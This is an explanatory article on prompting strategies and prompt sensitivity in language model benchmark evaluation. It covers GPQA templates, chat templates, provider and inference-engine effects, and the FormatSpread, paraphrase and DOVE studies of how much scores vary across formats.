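# Prompting strategies and prompt sensitivity in the evaluation of language models

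## How a query becomes a model input

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. To measure what a model can do, researchers and companies run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. These percentages appear in the announcement of almost every new model, and people outside the field use them to judge how fast the technology is improving.

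To test a model on a benchmark question, an evaluator puts instructions around the question, may add a few solved examples, and sends the result through software that adds more text and markup. A prompting strategy is the rule that turns the question into an input. The same model can score differently on the same questions under a different strategy, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. They disagree about how large the effect is in current models and what it means for claims that a model can or cannot do something. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what an evaluator changed, so this section follows one question from the benchmark to the model.

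### One question under four templates

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, used it in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter to show how much implementations of a single benchmark can differ. It is a good test case because each prompt contains only a question, four possible answers and some surrounding text. The real questions are difficult for non-specialists, so the example here is an invented, much easier one about the half-life of a radioactive sample.

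EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a widely used evaluation program called the lm-evaluation-harness. One of its GPQA templates turns the question into this:

```
What is the correct answer to this question: A radioactive sample has a half-life of 6 hours. What fraction of it is left after 24 hours?
Choices:
(A) 1/4
(B) 1/8
(C) 1/16
(D) 1/24
Let's think step by step:
```

OpenAI published evaluation code alongside gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). That code produces this instead:

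```
A radioactive sample has a half-life of 6 hours. What fraction of it is left after 24 hours?

(A) 1/4
(B) 1/8
(C) 1/16
(D) 1/24

Express your final answer as the corresponding option 'A', 'B', 'C', or 'D'.
```

A person would answer C to both prompts and hardly notice the difference, but a language model continues text, and the two prompts give it different text to continue. EleutherAI's version ends at the start of a worked solution, so the natural continuation is to work it out. The gpt-oss version ends with an instruction about the form of the answer and doesn't mention reasoning.

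Epoch AI compares two more templates, one from OpenAI's *simple evals*, a small library that the company used for its published scores, and one from openbench, a library from the chip company Groq. The openbench wording is the same as the simple-evals wording, except that it omits the last sentence, which contains the instruction to think step by step. The templates also come with different settings. These settings include the system message, which is text placed before the conversation, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is.

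| Template | Instructions | Option labels | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Before and after the question; step by step | (A) | None | 0 (for models behind an API) |
| simple-evals | Before the question; fixed form for the last line; step by step | A) | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | After the question; answer with a letter | (A) | None | 1.0 |
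| openbench | Before the question; fixed form for the last line | A) | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model under different prompts and temperatures, and the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating a single set-up produced a range at least as wide.

The answer letters are also part of the template. The GPQA data files have one field for the correct answer and three for incorrect answers, with no letters attached, so the evaluation code has to put the four answers in order. tadamcz's *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)* shuffles them at random and then determines which letter is correct. According to a comment in the code, the shuffling option built into Inspect, the evaluation framework it uses, should be avoided because at the time that option also modified the messages sent to the model.

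Leaving the options unshuffled can be worse. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) selected 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that the correct answer was in position A for every one in their prepared copy. A program that always printed "A" would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it scored 23.8%.

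### Queries, strategies and scores

The idea that a prompt is the output of a function is older than chat models. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) distinguished the original task input, such as a film review, from the prompt that the model receives, and used a template to map one to the other. The template added a handful of "trigger tokens", which were chosen by a computer search and were the same for every review. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text.) A template can work as a function without making sense to a person. The best one the search found for RoBERTa, a model of that period, put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review.

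A year later Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, named the mapping a "prompting function". In their account, a template has a slot for the input and a slot for the answer. "I love this movie." becomes "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie.", the model fills [Z], and a further step maps the answer ("good", "fantastic", "boring") to the label the task calls for. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, likewise define a prompt template as a function with one or more variables that are replaced by text or other media to make a prompt. They also point out that the meaning of "prompt" has changed. In the 2020 paper on GPT-3, if the text was "Translate English to French: llama", the prompt was only "llama" and the rest was the task description, whereas most authors now use "prompt" for the entire string.

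A query is the question or task in the evaluation set before anyone adds anything to it. A prompting strategy is any function that turns a query into a prompt. The simplest kind is a prompt template, a fixed text with slots for the query. The format is the part of a template that carries no meaning, such as the choice between "(A)" and "A)", one line break and two, or capitals and lower case. A paraphrase rewords the instruction while asking for the same task. The model input is the full sequence of tokens that the model processes, and it usually contains more than the prompt.

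Write *q* for a query and *s* for the strategy, so that the prompt is *s(q)*. A wrapper *w* adds whatever the software adds and turns the result into tokens. The model *M*, running with its generation settings, produces an output, and a scoring rule *g* turns the output into a mark. Over a set of *n* queries:

**score = (1/n) · Σ g( M( w( s(qᵢ) ) ) )**

The scoring rule also needs the reference answer to each query, which the formula omits for readability. At a temperature above zero, *M* can give different outputs for the same input, so evaluators run the whole set repeatedly and average the results. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for GPQA-Diamond, and tadamcz's code does 16.

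The formula uses *M* only in combination with the other functions. A score such as 78% therefore measures the combination of model, strategy, wrapper and scoring rule on that set of queries, and "the model scores 78%" is shorthand that works as long as everyone uses the same *s*, *w* and *g*. If an evaluator keeps *M*, *w* and *g* fixed and tries a set of templates for *s*, the spread is the best score minus the worst. Elicitation is the effort to find the strategy and settings under which a model does best.

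The scoring rule also depends on the prompting strategy. Exact matching extracts a short answer from the output, usually with a text pattern, and marks it correct only if it equals the reference. Log-likelihood scoring needs no generated text. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Liu and colleagues call this procedure "answer search". An LLM judge is a second language model that checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, as in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

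In practice, evaluators often change *s* and *g* together without meaning to. According to the lm-evaluation-harness tutorial *your first task*, a user of EleutherAI's program names the columns that hold the question, the options and the answer, then picks one of four layouts: lettered options, a gap to fill, free text, or step-by-step reasoning. A suffix on the task's name switches between them. The layout also sets the output type and the scoring, so someone who compares two layouts this way may also be comparing two scoring rules.

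### From a fixed template to a scaffold

The GPQA templates above put the same words around every query. A more elaborate template adds few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the query. Schulhoff and colleagues give a short prompt in which "Night: Noche" is followed by "Morning:". It contains no instruction, but the obvious continuation is the Spanish word for morning. An evaluator who uses few-shot examples has to decide which ones to include, how many, and in what order, and all of those decisions are part of *s*.

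Evaluators also choose how to present the examples to the model. The evaluation set-up in *Ambient LLMs* (2026) presents them in some tasks as earlier turns of a conversation, as if the model had already answered several questions, and in other tasks as one block of raw text. Two evaluators could therefore use the same five examples, word for word, and still give the model different inputs.

The added text can also vary from query to query. The template in tadamcz's code has a slot for the list of permitted letters, which the program fills according to how many options the question has. This matters for benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, where the number of options varies. Manik and Wang's first prompt for TruthfulQA restricted answers to the letters A to E, which did no harm while every correct answer was A. Once they shuffled the options, a correct answer could be F, so they removed the restriction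 from the prompt and made the answer extractor accept the additional letters. A more elaborate strategy keeps a pool of a thousand solved problems and puts the five most similar ones before each query. The added text is still a function of the query, but it can't be written as a single template.

Strategies with more than one turn are a bigger departure, because there the model's own output becomes part of the input. The classic case comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and it has two stages:

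1. The program inserts the query into "Q: [X]. A: Let's think step by step." and the model writes out some reasoning.
2. The program joins together that whole prompt, the reasoning and a closing phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and sends the result back. From the new output it takes the first thing that has the right form. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the answer is 375.

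On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this strategy raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The closing phrase could matter just as much as the first prompt, which got more attention. Kojima and colleagues tested their baseline, which omits the reasoning step, with two versions of the phrase. On StrategyQA, where the questions have yes-or-no answers, the baseline scored 12.7% with a phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with "The answer is". Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the score of 12.7% probably reflects outputs from which the program could not extract a yes or no, and is a poor measure of the model's ability to answer the questions.

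Schulhoff and colleagues call such a sequence a prompt chain. In the notation, the first prompt is still *s(q)*, but the second is *s(q, h)*, where the history *h* consists of the first prompt and the model's reply to it. Because the second prompt includes the model's own reply, it cannot be written out in full in advance, and two models under the same two-turn strategy receive different second prompts.

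A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory over many steps. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the conversation format on which it trained the gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model outputs a request to call a weather function. The surrounding software runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and sends everything back, including the reasoning that led to the request, so that the model can write an answer or call another tool. Each new input is still *s(q, h)*, but *h* now also includes whatever the tools returned. Two runs of the same query can produce different histories from the first tool call onward, so the model then works from different text. The evaluator can keep the scaffold's code constant but not the inputs it will generate. Epoch AI found that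 the choice of scaffold affects the score more than anything else in the set-up on benchmarks that consist of long tasks, such as repairing bugs in real software.

### What the software adds

After the strategy produces a prompt, the prompt passes through several layers of software before it reaches the model. Evaluators control some of these layers and may not know about others.

The system message is the most visible addition to a query. In OpenAI's simple-evals library, it depends on the model. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 receive "You are a helpful assistant.", two Claude models from Anthropic receive a lengthy text, and OpenAI's o-series reasoning models receive no system message, which OpenAI notes they did not support. In the library's documentation, OpenAI writes that "evals are sensitive to prompting". It describes few-shot examples and role-play ("You are an expert software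 programmer") as leftovers from when models were weaker, and prefers a plain instruction to reason step by step because that resembles real use. But the GPQA scores in a single column of this library's results were obtained with more than one system message.

The next step is the chat template, the markup that turns a conversation into a single sequence in the format on which the chat model was trained. In its gpt-oss form, the half-life question is put into the harmony format. The finished input starts with a marker that opens a message, followed by the word "system". This message identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff date, the current date, the line "Reasoning: high" (or medium, or low) and a list of the "channels" that separate the model's reasoning from its final answer. Another marker closes the message. The question follows in a separate message labelled "user",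 and the input ends with the opening of a message labelled "assistant", which the model completes. If the evaluator has supplied what most people call a system prompt, the format puts it in a separate "developer" message, which ranks below the system message when instructions conflict.

The reasoning line in that list sets the reasoning effort, which is a parameter in an API request but reaches gpt-oss as text in the input. The current date is also text in the input, so if an evaluation is run on Tuesday and repeated on Wednesday, the inputs differ by a token or two unless someone has pinned the date.

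The evidence on whether an evaluator should apply the chat template is mixed. OpenAI is emphatic that gpt-oss will not work correctly without harmony. However, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six other models on 200 mathematics questions each, with the content of the prompt held fixed, and found that applying the template lowered accuracy on all of them, usually by a good deal. The paper was trying to reproduce the results of an earlier study, which had applied the template to three of its models but not to a fourth. I would not read much into the direction of the effect from one sample of mathematics questions, but a score published without noting whether the evaluator used a template is missing important information.

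A prompting strategy can also conflict with a chat template. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes how EleutherAI's harness presents MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, to chat models. The harness inserts "Answer: Let's think step by step" into the conversation, a convention from when models only continued text. Qwen 3, the model in the example, was trained to reason between two special markers, which the inserted text prevents. The strategy and the template are each reasonable alone, but together they produce an input, *w(s(q))*, unlike anything in the model's training.

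The tokeniser then converts the text into a list of integers. Markers in the chat template have their own integers (in harmony, the one that opens a message is 200006). The same characters typed as ordinary text would normally become several unrelated tokens, so two inputs that look identical on the screen can reach the model as different token sequences.

The list of integers also has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A long few-shot prompt or scaffold history can exceed this limit. Some software then returns an error. Other software cuts the input, either from the front, which loses the instructions and the first examples, or from the end, which loses the query. Few people check which end their software cuts. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host the same open-weight model offer different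 context windows, so a prompt that fits at one host can be too long at another.

Even the choice of API, the interface through which the evaluator's program sends its requests, can affect the score. Epoch AI cites two examples. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, from its newer API, and the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Epoch AI doesn't explain what caused the differences. OpenAI's harmony guide suggests a possible cause. It says that after a tool call, the model's next input should include its earlier reasoning, so an API that discards that reasoning would leave the model to continue without it.

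### Changed inputs and faulty service

Many providers host open-weight models, and Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider affects scores. It ran gpt-oss 120B (at all three reasoning levels), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, paid for the runs on its platform.

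One fault on Epoch AI's list clearly changed the input. When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model scored the same at low, medium and high. Given how harmony handles the setting, all three runs probably carried the same reasoning line, perhaps the default, "medium". An evaluator who tested only the high setting would have published a score under the wrong label, and no single answer would have revealed the error.

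Most of the other faults had nothing to do with the prompt:

- Some providers refused requests because too many were coming in.
- Some returned empty responses, or responses that stopped in the middle although the model had not reached its length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower output limits than they advertised, which also cut answers short.
- A few responses took longer than the ten minutes allowed, and now and then a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

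Length limits matter more than they used to because reasoning models write so much before they answer. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI excluded providers that could not supply that many. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. For published results, it normally resolves errors first, so the gaps it found between providers are larger than a careful evaluator would report, but about right for an evaluator who leaves errors unresolved.

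In all of these cases *s* worked correctly, but either the request never got through or the output reached *g* damaged or not at all. Calling the resulting drop "prompt sensitivity" would be a mistake, though an easy one to make with only a table of scores.

The service can also change a score when every request succeeds and every answer arrives whole. Inference engines, the software that runs a model's calculations, differ in how they round numbers and order sums. A tiny difference in a probability can change one token, and everything the model writes after that token may differ. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the engine's effect by applying the chat template outside the engine, so that each engine received the same text. They also fixed the weights and the hardware, and had the model always choose the most probable token. Scores still differed,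 by as much as 16.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, and by 8.6 points (17 of 198 questions) for the same model on GPQA-Diamond. They trace the differences to optimisations in the engines and to some engines' default settings for processing probabilities.

The 16.6-point gap is a worst case, and most of it comes from one engine, Ollama. Without Ollama, the gap on GSM8K falls to about 5 points. Even that gap arose with an unchanged prompt, so if a study tests two wordings on different engines, a 5-point difference between them could come from the engines rather than the wording.

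Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found both kinds of effect in one experiment. They ran three small models, of roughly a billion parameters each, through five frameworks, again with no randomness in the choice of tokens. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications, used the same weights and engine as their reference set-up, but the scores of a Llama model moved by 4.9 points on average over 14 measures. They attribute this to how LangChain handles the prompt, which makes it a change in *w*. With vLLM, a fast inference engine, the Llama scores hardly moved but those of a Qwen model moved by 2.5 points, which they attribute to the arithmetic. The two effects look the same in a results table, and only comparing the inputs can distinguish them.

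### Recording the exact input

The inputs are easy to compare when a model's weights are open. OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-120b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives the few lines of code needed. The function apply_chat_template takes the list of messages and returns the tokens. An evaluator can save those tokens, turn them back into text and read a few of the inputs before starting the run. This would reveal a missing system message, a reasoning line with the wrong level, or a framework that rewrites messages when it shuffles options. For a scaffold, the evaluator would need to save every input at every step, because the code alone does not determine them.

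Repeating a run requires more than the tokens. Manik and Wang recommend also recording the model's exact identifier and revision, the behaviour of the tokeniser and chat template, the generation settings, a versioned copy of the prompt and the rule for extracting answers. Masoudian and colleagues add the inference framework and its version. Few papers report all of this. Pape and colleagues analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that authors rarely name the software that ran the model.

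With a closed model, the evaluator can save only the request. The company applies the chat template and the tokeniser on its own servers, may add text there, and can change any of this from one month to the next. Many APIs report how many input tokens they charged for, and an unexplained surplus suggests that the company added text, but doesn't show what the text is. Closed chat APIs also generally don't return the probabilities of text that the evaluator supplies, which rules out ordinary log-likelihood scoring. The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* lists the GPQA tasks in EleutherAI's harness, which include versions with and without few-shot examples, step-by-step reasoning and free generation. Only the versions in which the model writes out its answer can be used with a closed chat API.

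Outsiders can check a deployment if they have a reference copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, token by token, on 2,000 prompts. Some providers' answers stayed close to the copy's and others diverged, but the comparison could not show why. A provider might have compressed the model heavily, or only used a different chat template or tokeniser. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model, so they depend on what the company discloses about its own evaluations. In OpenAI's table of simple-evals results, the system message column has an entry for each of OpenAI's own models but reads "unknown" for all ten models from other companies, whose scores OpenAI took from published reports.

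## The view that one prompt template says little about a model

An evaluator who has saved every model input can repeat a run exactly, but the repeat doesn't show what score a different template would have produced. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, distinguish this test of whether the computation is repeatable from a test of whether the measurement is robust, which involves changing the wording, the answer order or the solved examples.

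Some researchers hold that a score from a single template is too unreliable to support claims about a model, and that evaluators should report a range or distribution of scores over many templates. They point out that an evaluator usually has no reason to prefer one template to hundreds of others with the same meaning, yet scores can differ a lot between them. The differences also vary from model to model, so giving every model the same template doesn't cancel them out. If this is right, a ranking based on one template per task depends partly on which template the evaluator happened to choose.

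This view predates any large-scale measurement of prompt sensitivity. In June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted that he and a colleague had raised an internal model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, by 6 to 10 points by writing the option labels as "(A)" instead of "A". He concluded that evaluating a task means averaging over all the prompts that describe it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, cite his post as anecdotal evidence and test the effect systematically. Their study and a larger one from 2024 are still the main evidence for this view. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are not estimates for current models.

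### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues wanted to change only things that should make no difference. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates formats from a small grammar that they wrote by hand. The basic unit of the grammar is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for text. A format joins several fields with a spacer. This one has two fields, with two vertical bars between them:

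```
Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}
```

For multiple-choice tasks, the grammar also builds lists of options. It has six numbering styles (digits, letters and Roman numerals of various kinds) and six ways to punctuate them, so it can produce labels such as "3.", "[ii]" and "(A)".

Two formats are equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors and all of their parts are equivalent in turn. The capitals, separators, spacers and option labels can differ. Under this definition, the next format is equivalent to the first:

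```
PASSAGE - {text}
ANSWER - {text}
```

A format that began with "Text:" would not be equivalent, because replacing a descriptor even with a synonym can change the meaning. Other rules keep the formats natural. For example, a format can't put a line break between a descriptor and its text if the next field follows on the same line as the text. Separators that match in a task's original format have to change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also changes any mention of A and B in the instruction.

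The strict definition helps the argument. When two differently worded instructions give different scores, a critic can reply that they were slightly different requests. That reply is much less convincing when the prompts differ only by a colon.

The program builds the final prompt from the task's instruction, one or five solved examples, and the query, in that order. It writes the examples and the query in the chosen format. The examples and their order stay the same for every format, so they can't account for any difference in the scores.

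### Finding the best and worst format on a budget

Sclar and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity on a task by its spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Computing this exactly means running every format on every query, which takes 800,000 evaluations for one model on one task with 320 formats and 2,500 queries. To avoid most of these evaluations, FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which slot machine arm to pull without knowing the machines' payout rates. Each format is an arm, and a pull runs that format on a small batch of queries not yet used with it.

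The program chooses its pulls by Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, it keeps a Beta distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible accuracy between 0 and 1. The distribution starts as Beta(α, 5), and the program picks α so that the mean equals the accuracy of the task's original format. If the original format scores 60%, α is 7.5, because 7.5 / (7.5 + 5) = 0.6.
2. It draws one random accuracy from each format's distribution and selects the format with the highest draw.
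3. It runs the selected format on a batch of, say, 20 new queries. It adds the number of correct answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second. If 8 of the 20 answers are correct, the distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), which has a mean of about 48%.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half of the budget, and by then it has a candidate for the best format.
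5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format. It keeps all the results so far, and now selects the format with the lowest draw.

A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tested again. A format that has clearly done badly rarely does, and the program stops testing it until the search for the worst format begins. In a test with 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling found a spread within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of up to 4 points, and Upper Confidence Bound, another standard bandit method, gave one of up to 11. FormatSpread needs only a model's outputs, so it also works through an API. A search on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

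Sclar and colleagues found that a simpler program, which starts with one format and keeps any small change that raises the score, is unlikely to work. In sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily in about 33% of cases, which is the rate a random order would produce.

### How far the scores moved

The 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification, came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most results use log-likelihood scoring. Strict matching of the generated text gave even larger spreads.

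With only 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up, and on several tasks it was over 70. The spread persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues then searched 320 formats per task with the two most expensive models. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of 14.8 or more, and the maximum was 56. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17 and the maximum 88. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-3.5 API didn't supply the probabilities needed for log-likelihood scoring.

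The best-known example is a task in which the model classifies a passage by the type of stereotype it contains: gender, profession, race or religion. With the first of these formats the accuracy was 0.043, and with the second it was 0.826:

```
passage:{text}
 answer:{text}

passage {text}
 answer {text}
```

Guessing among four labels would give an accuracy of about 0.25 if the labels were equally common. An accuracy of 0.043 therefore suggests that the colons made the model consistently favour a wrong label, and it is weak evidence of whether the model can tell the types apart. Under strict matching, the version with colons scored higher on the same task, 0.612 against 0.332, so the example does not show that colons are bad.

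Such examples are the extremes of a large search. When Sclar and colleagues made single random changes to prompt formats, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more under log-likelihood scoring, so most had a small effect. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. That is much smaller than 78 points, but many published claims of progress rest on differences of a few points.

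The spread also depends on how many formats an evaluator tries, since adding formats can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A reported spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats, because a model tested with 320 formats will tend to look more sensitive than one tested with 10.

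### Rewording the instruction

Most evaluators who write their own prompts change the words as well as the punctuation. *State of What Art?*, a 2024 paper by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, studied instruction paraphrases on a much larger scale, covering 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million evaluated instances. Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, a benchmark of elementary language tasks such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Another 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, and 14 from the more general BIG-bench Lite.

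They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate about 5,000 paraphrases of the original instructions for the 25 tasks from LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. They asked the model either to rephrase an instruction directly or to describe the task first and then write new instructions. In a third method, they split the second into separate requests for a description, an instruction with examples, and a finished template. One member of the group read every paraphrase and kept those that were coherent and still asked for the same task, which was 90% for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked 375 of them, and the two annotators agreed that more than 85% of these were correct.

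Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models in their main experiment, and ran the 11 largest on BIG-bench Hard as well. They gave four OpenAI models only a small-scale test, partly because of cost and partly because closed APIs reportedly alter the prompt. Small edits had large effects in both groups. The accuracy of Nous-Hermes, an open model, rose from 4% to 65% when an instruction to create a word without a certain letter ended in a colon instead of a full stop. GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked which of two words is longer, and putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70% on one wording of the question but lowered it from 55% to 24% on another.

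These figures probably overstate the effect on an average benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the ten LMENTRY tasks with the lowest scores in the original paper to bring out differences between models, and their tables of small edits show pairs with large gaps. Some paraphrases may also have appeared in the models' training data, which would make them easier than others for an irrelevant reason. Scores still varied on the BIG-bench Lite tasks, which were a check on this because other researchers had written 7 to 12 paraphrases of each task by hand after the models were trained.

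People who compare two instructions by eye can disagree about whether they mean the same thing. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard, requiring the original and altered text to be true in exactly the same circumstances. They change vocabulary and sentence structure with separate procedures, and test 23 models on MMLU, the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, and the medical benchmark AMEGA.

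### Why a shared template is not automatically fair

One defence of using a single template is that a bad one lowers every model's score equally. If it lowers each score by 10 points, the published scores are all too low but the ranking is correct, and most readers care more about the ranking. This defence requires that templates that are bad for one model are also bad for others.

Sclar and colleagues tested this by checking how often the better of two formats for one model was also better for a second. The better format was the same in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, two sizes of the same model family, 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version. Chance would give 50%. An evaluator who chooses a format is therefore also choosing which model to favour, possibly without knowing which.

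Changing a single word can have the same effect. In the paraphrase study, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. An evaluator who gave both models the same instruction would have treated them equally, but the gap between their scores would have depended heavily on which word the instruction used.

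Formats can affect two models in opposite ways without changing which one scores higher, so Sclar and colleagues also measured reversals. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. The chance was the same for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. For the two larger LLaMA-2 models, both results were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals, so chance variation in the queries is unlikely to explain most of them. A single format was still usually a tolerable guide to the order of these two models, but 14% is a high reversal rate when one model has more than five times as many parameters as the other.

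For more than two models, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W, a statistic that measures how far a group of judges agree on a ranking. Here the judges are *m* templates, and each of them ranks *n* models by score. Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, and R̄ is the mean of these sums:

**W = 12 · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))**

With three templates and three models, if every template gives the same order, the rank sums are 3, 6 and 9, and W is 1. If each model comes first, second and third once each, the sums are all 6, and W is 0. If two templates agree and the third swaps the top two models, the sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78. With hundreds of templates, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

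Among the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases, W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on all ten LMENTRY tasks, a range that Mizrahi and colleagues class as weak agreement. It was between 0.63 and 0.87 on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, only two of which reached the level they class as strong. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. The choice of template significantly affected performance on 21 of the 25 tasks. Results were more mixed for the hand-written paraphrases of BIG-bench Lite. W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 there, and the effect was significant at the 5% level on 7 of the 14 tasks, although the test was less likely to detect a real effect with so few templates per task.

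Templates are only one cause of a low W. Models with nearly equal ability swap ranks easily, and each score was based on just 100 queries, which gives it a standard error of up to 5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks have at least one pair of paraphrases that rank most pairs of models in opposite orders. This result exaggerates the disagreement, because 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, and the most extreme of them will disagree sharply in any noisy data. The W values are better evidence because they use every template.

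### Changing several things at once

The 2023 study varied the format and the 2024 study mainly varied the wording, but a real template fixes both, along with many other choices. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) combined six styles of option label, seven separators, six orders of the options, thirteen phrasings of the instruction, and either zero or five solved examples, which gives 6,552 prompts for each question. They drew 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and published about 250 million model outputs with scores. Producing the collection took around 5,000 GPU-hours, so they used only open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

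The accuracy of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. As evidence against single templates, this range needs a qualification, because one of the option orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that strongly tends to choose the first option can then score close to 100% regardless of the questions. Manik and Wang's unshuffled copy of TruthfulQA has the same flaw, and a careful evaluator would not use such an order.

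The averages are more informative. To isolate one choice, Habba and colleagues averaged accuracy over all settings of the other four. Phrasing alone still changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points. The best setting again varied by model, as Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but only third best for Mistral. Adding solved examples generally made scores more stable, but the range with examples was still above 20 points on the datasets the paper plots. The standard template was unusually favourable for Mistral, whose accuracy with the original prompts was more than one standard deviation above its own average in 35 of MMLU's 57 subject areas.

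The collection also makes it possible to assess single questions, instead of whole benchmarks, across many templates. A model answered some questions incorrectly under every prompt variant and others correctly under all of them. Habba and colleagues propose defining a hard question as one that a model gets wrong under every variant. A wrong answer under one template might be due to a formatting detail such as a colon, but wrong answers under thousands of templates are good evidence that the model can't answer the question without more substantial help.

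### Reporting more than one number

If one score is not enough, an evaluator has to decide how to summarise many. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice depends on who will use the result, and they define four measures over a set of paraphrases:

| Measure | Formula | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum performance (MaxP) | Highest score over all templates | A developer building one application, who can choose the best template and keep it |
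| Average performance (AvgP) | Mean score over all templates | A company presenting a new model, which needs to show how it does across wordings |
| Saturation (Sat) | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | No separate user; it measures how close the average is to the best |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | Sat × MaxP | Someone choosing a model for a range of applications or for a chatbot, where prompts will vary |

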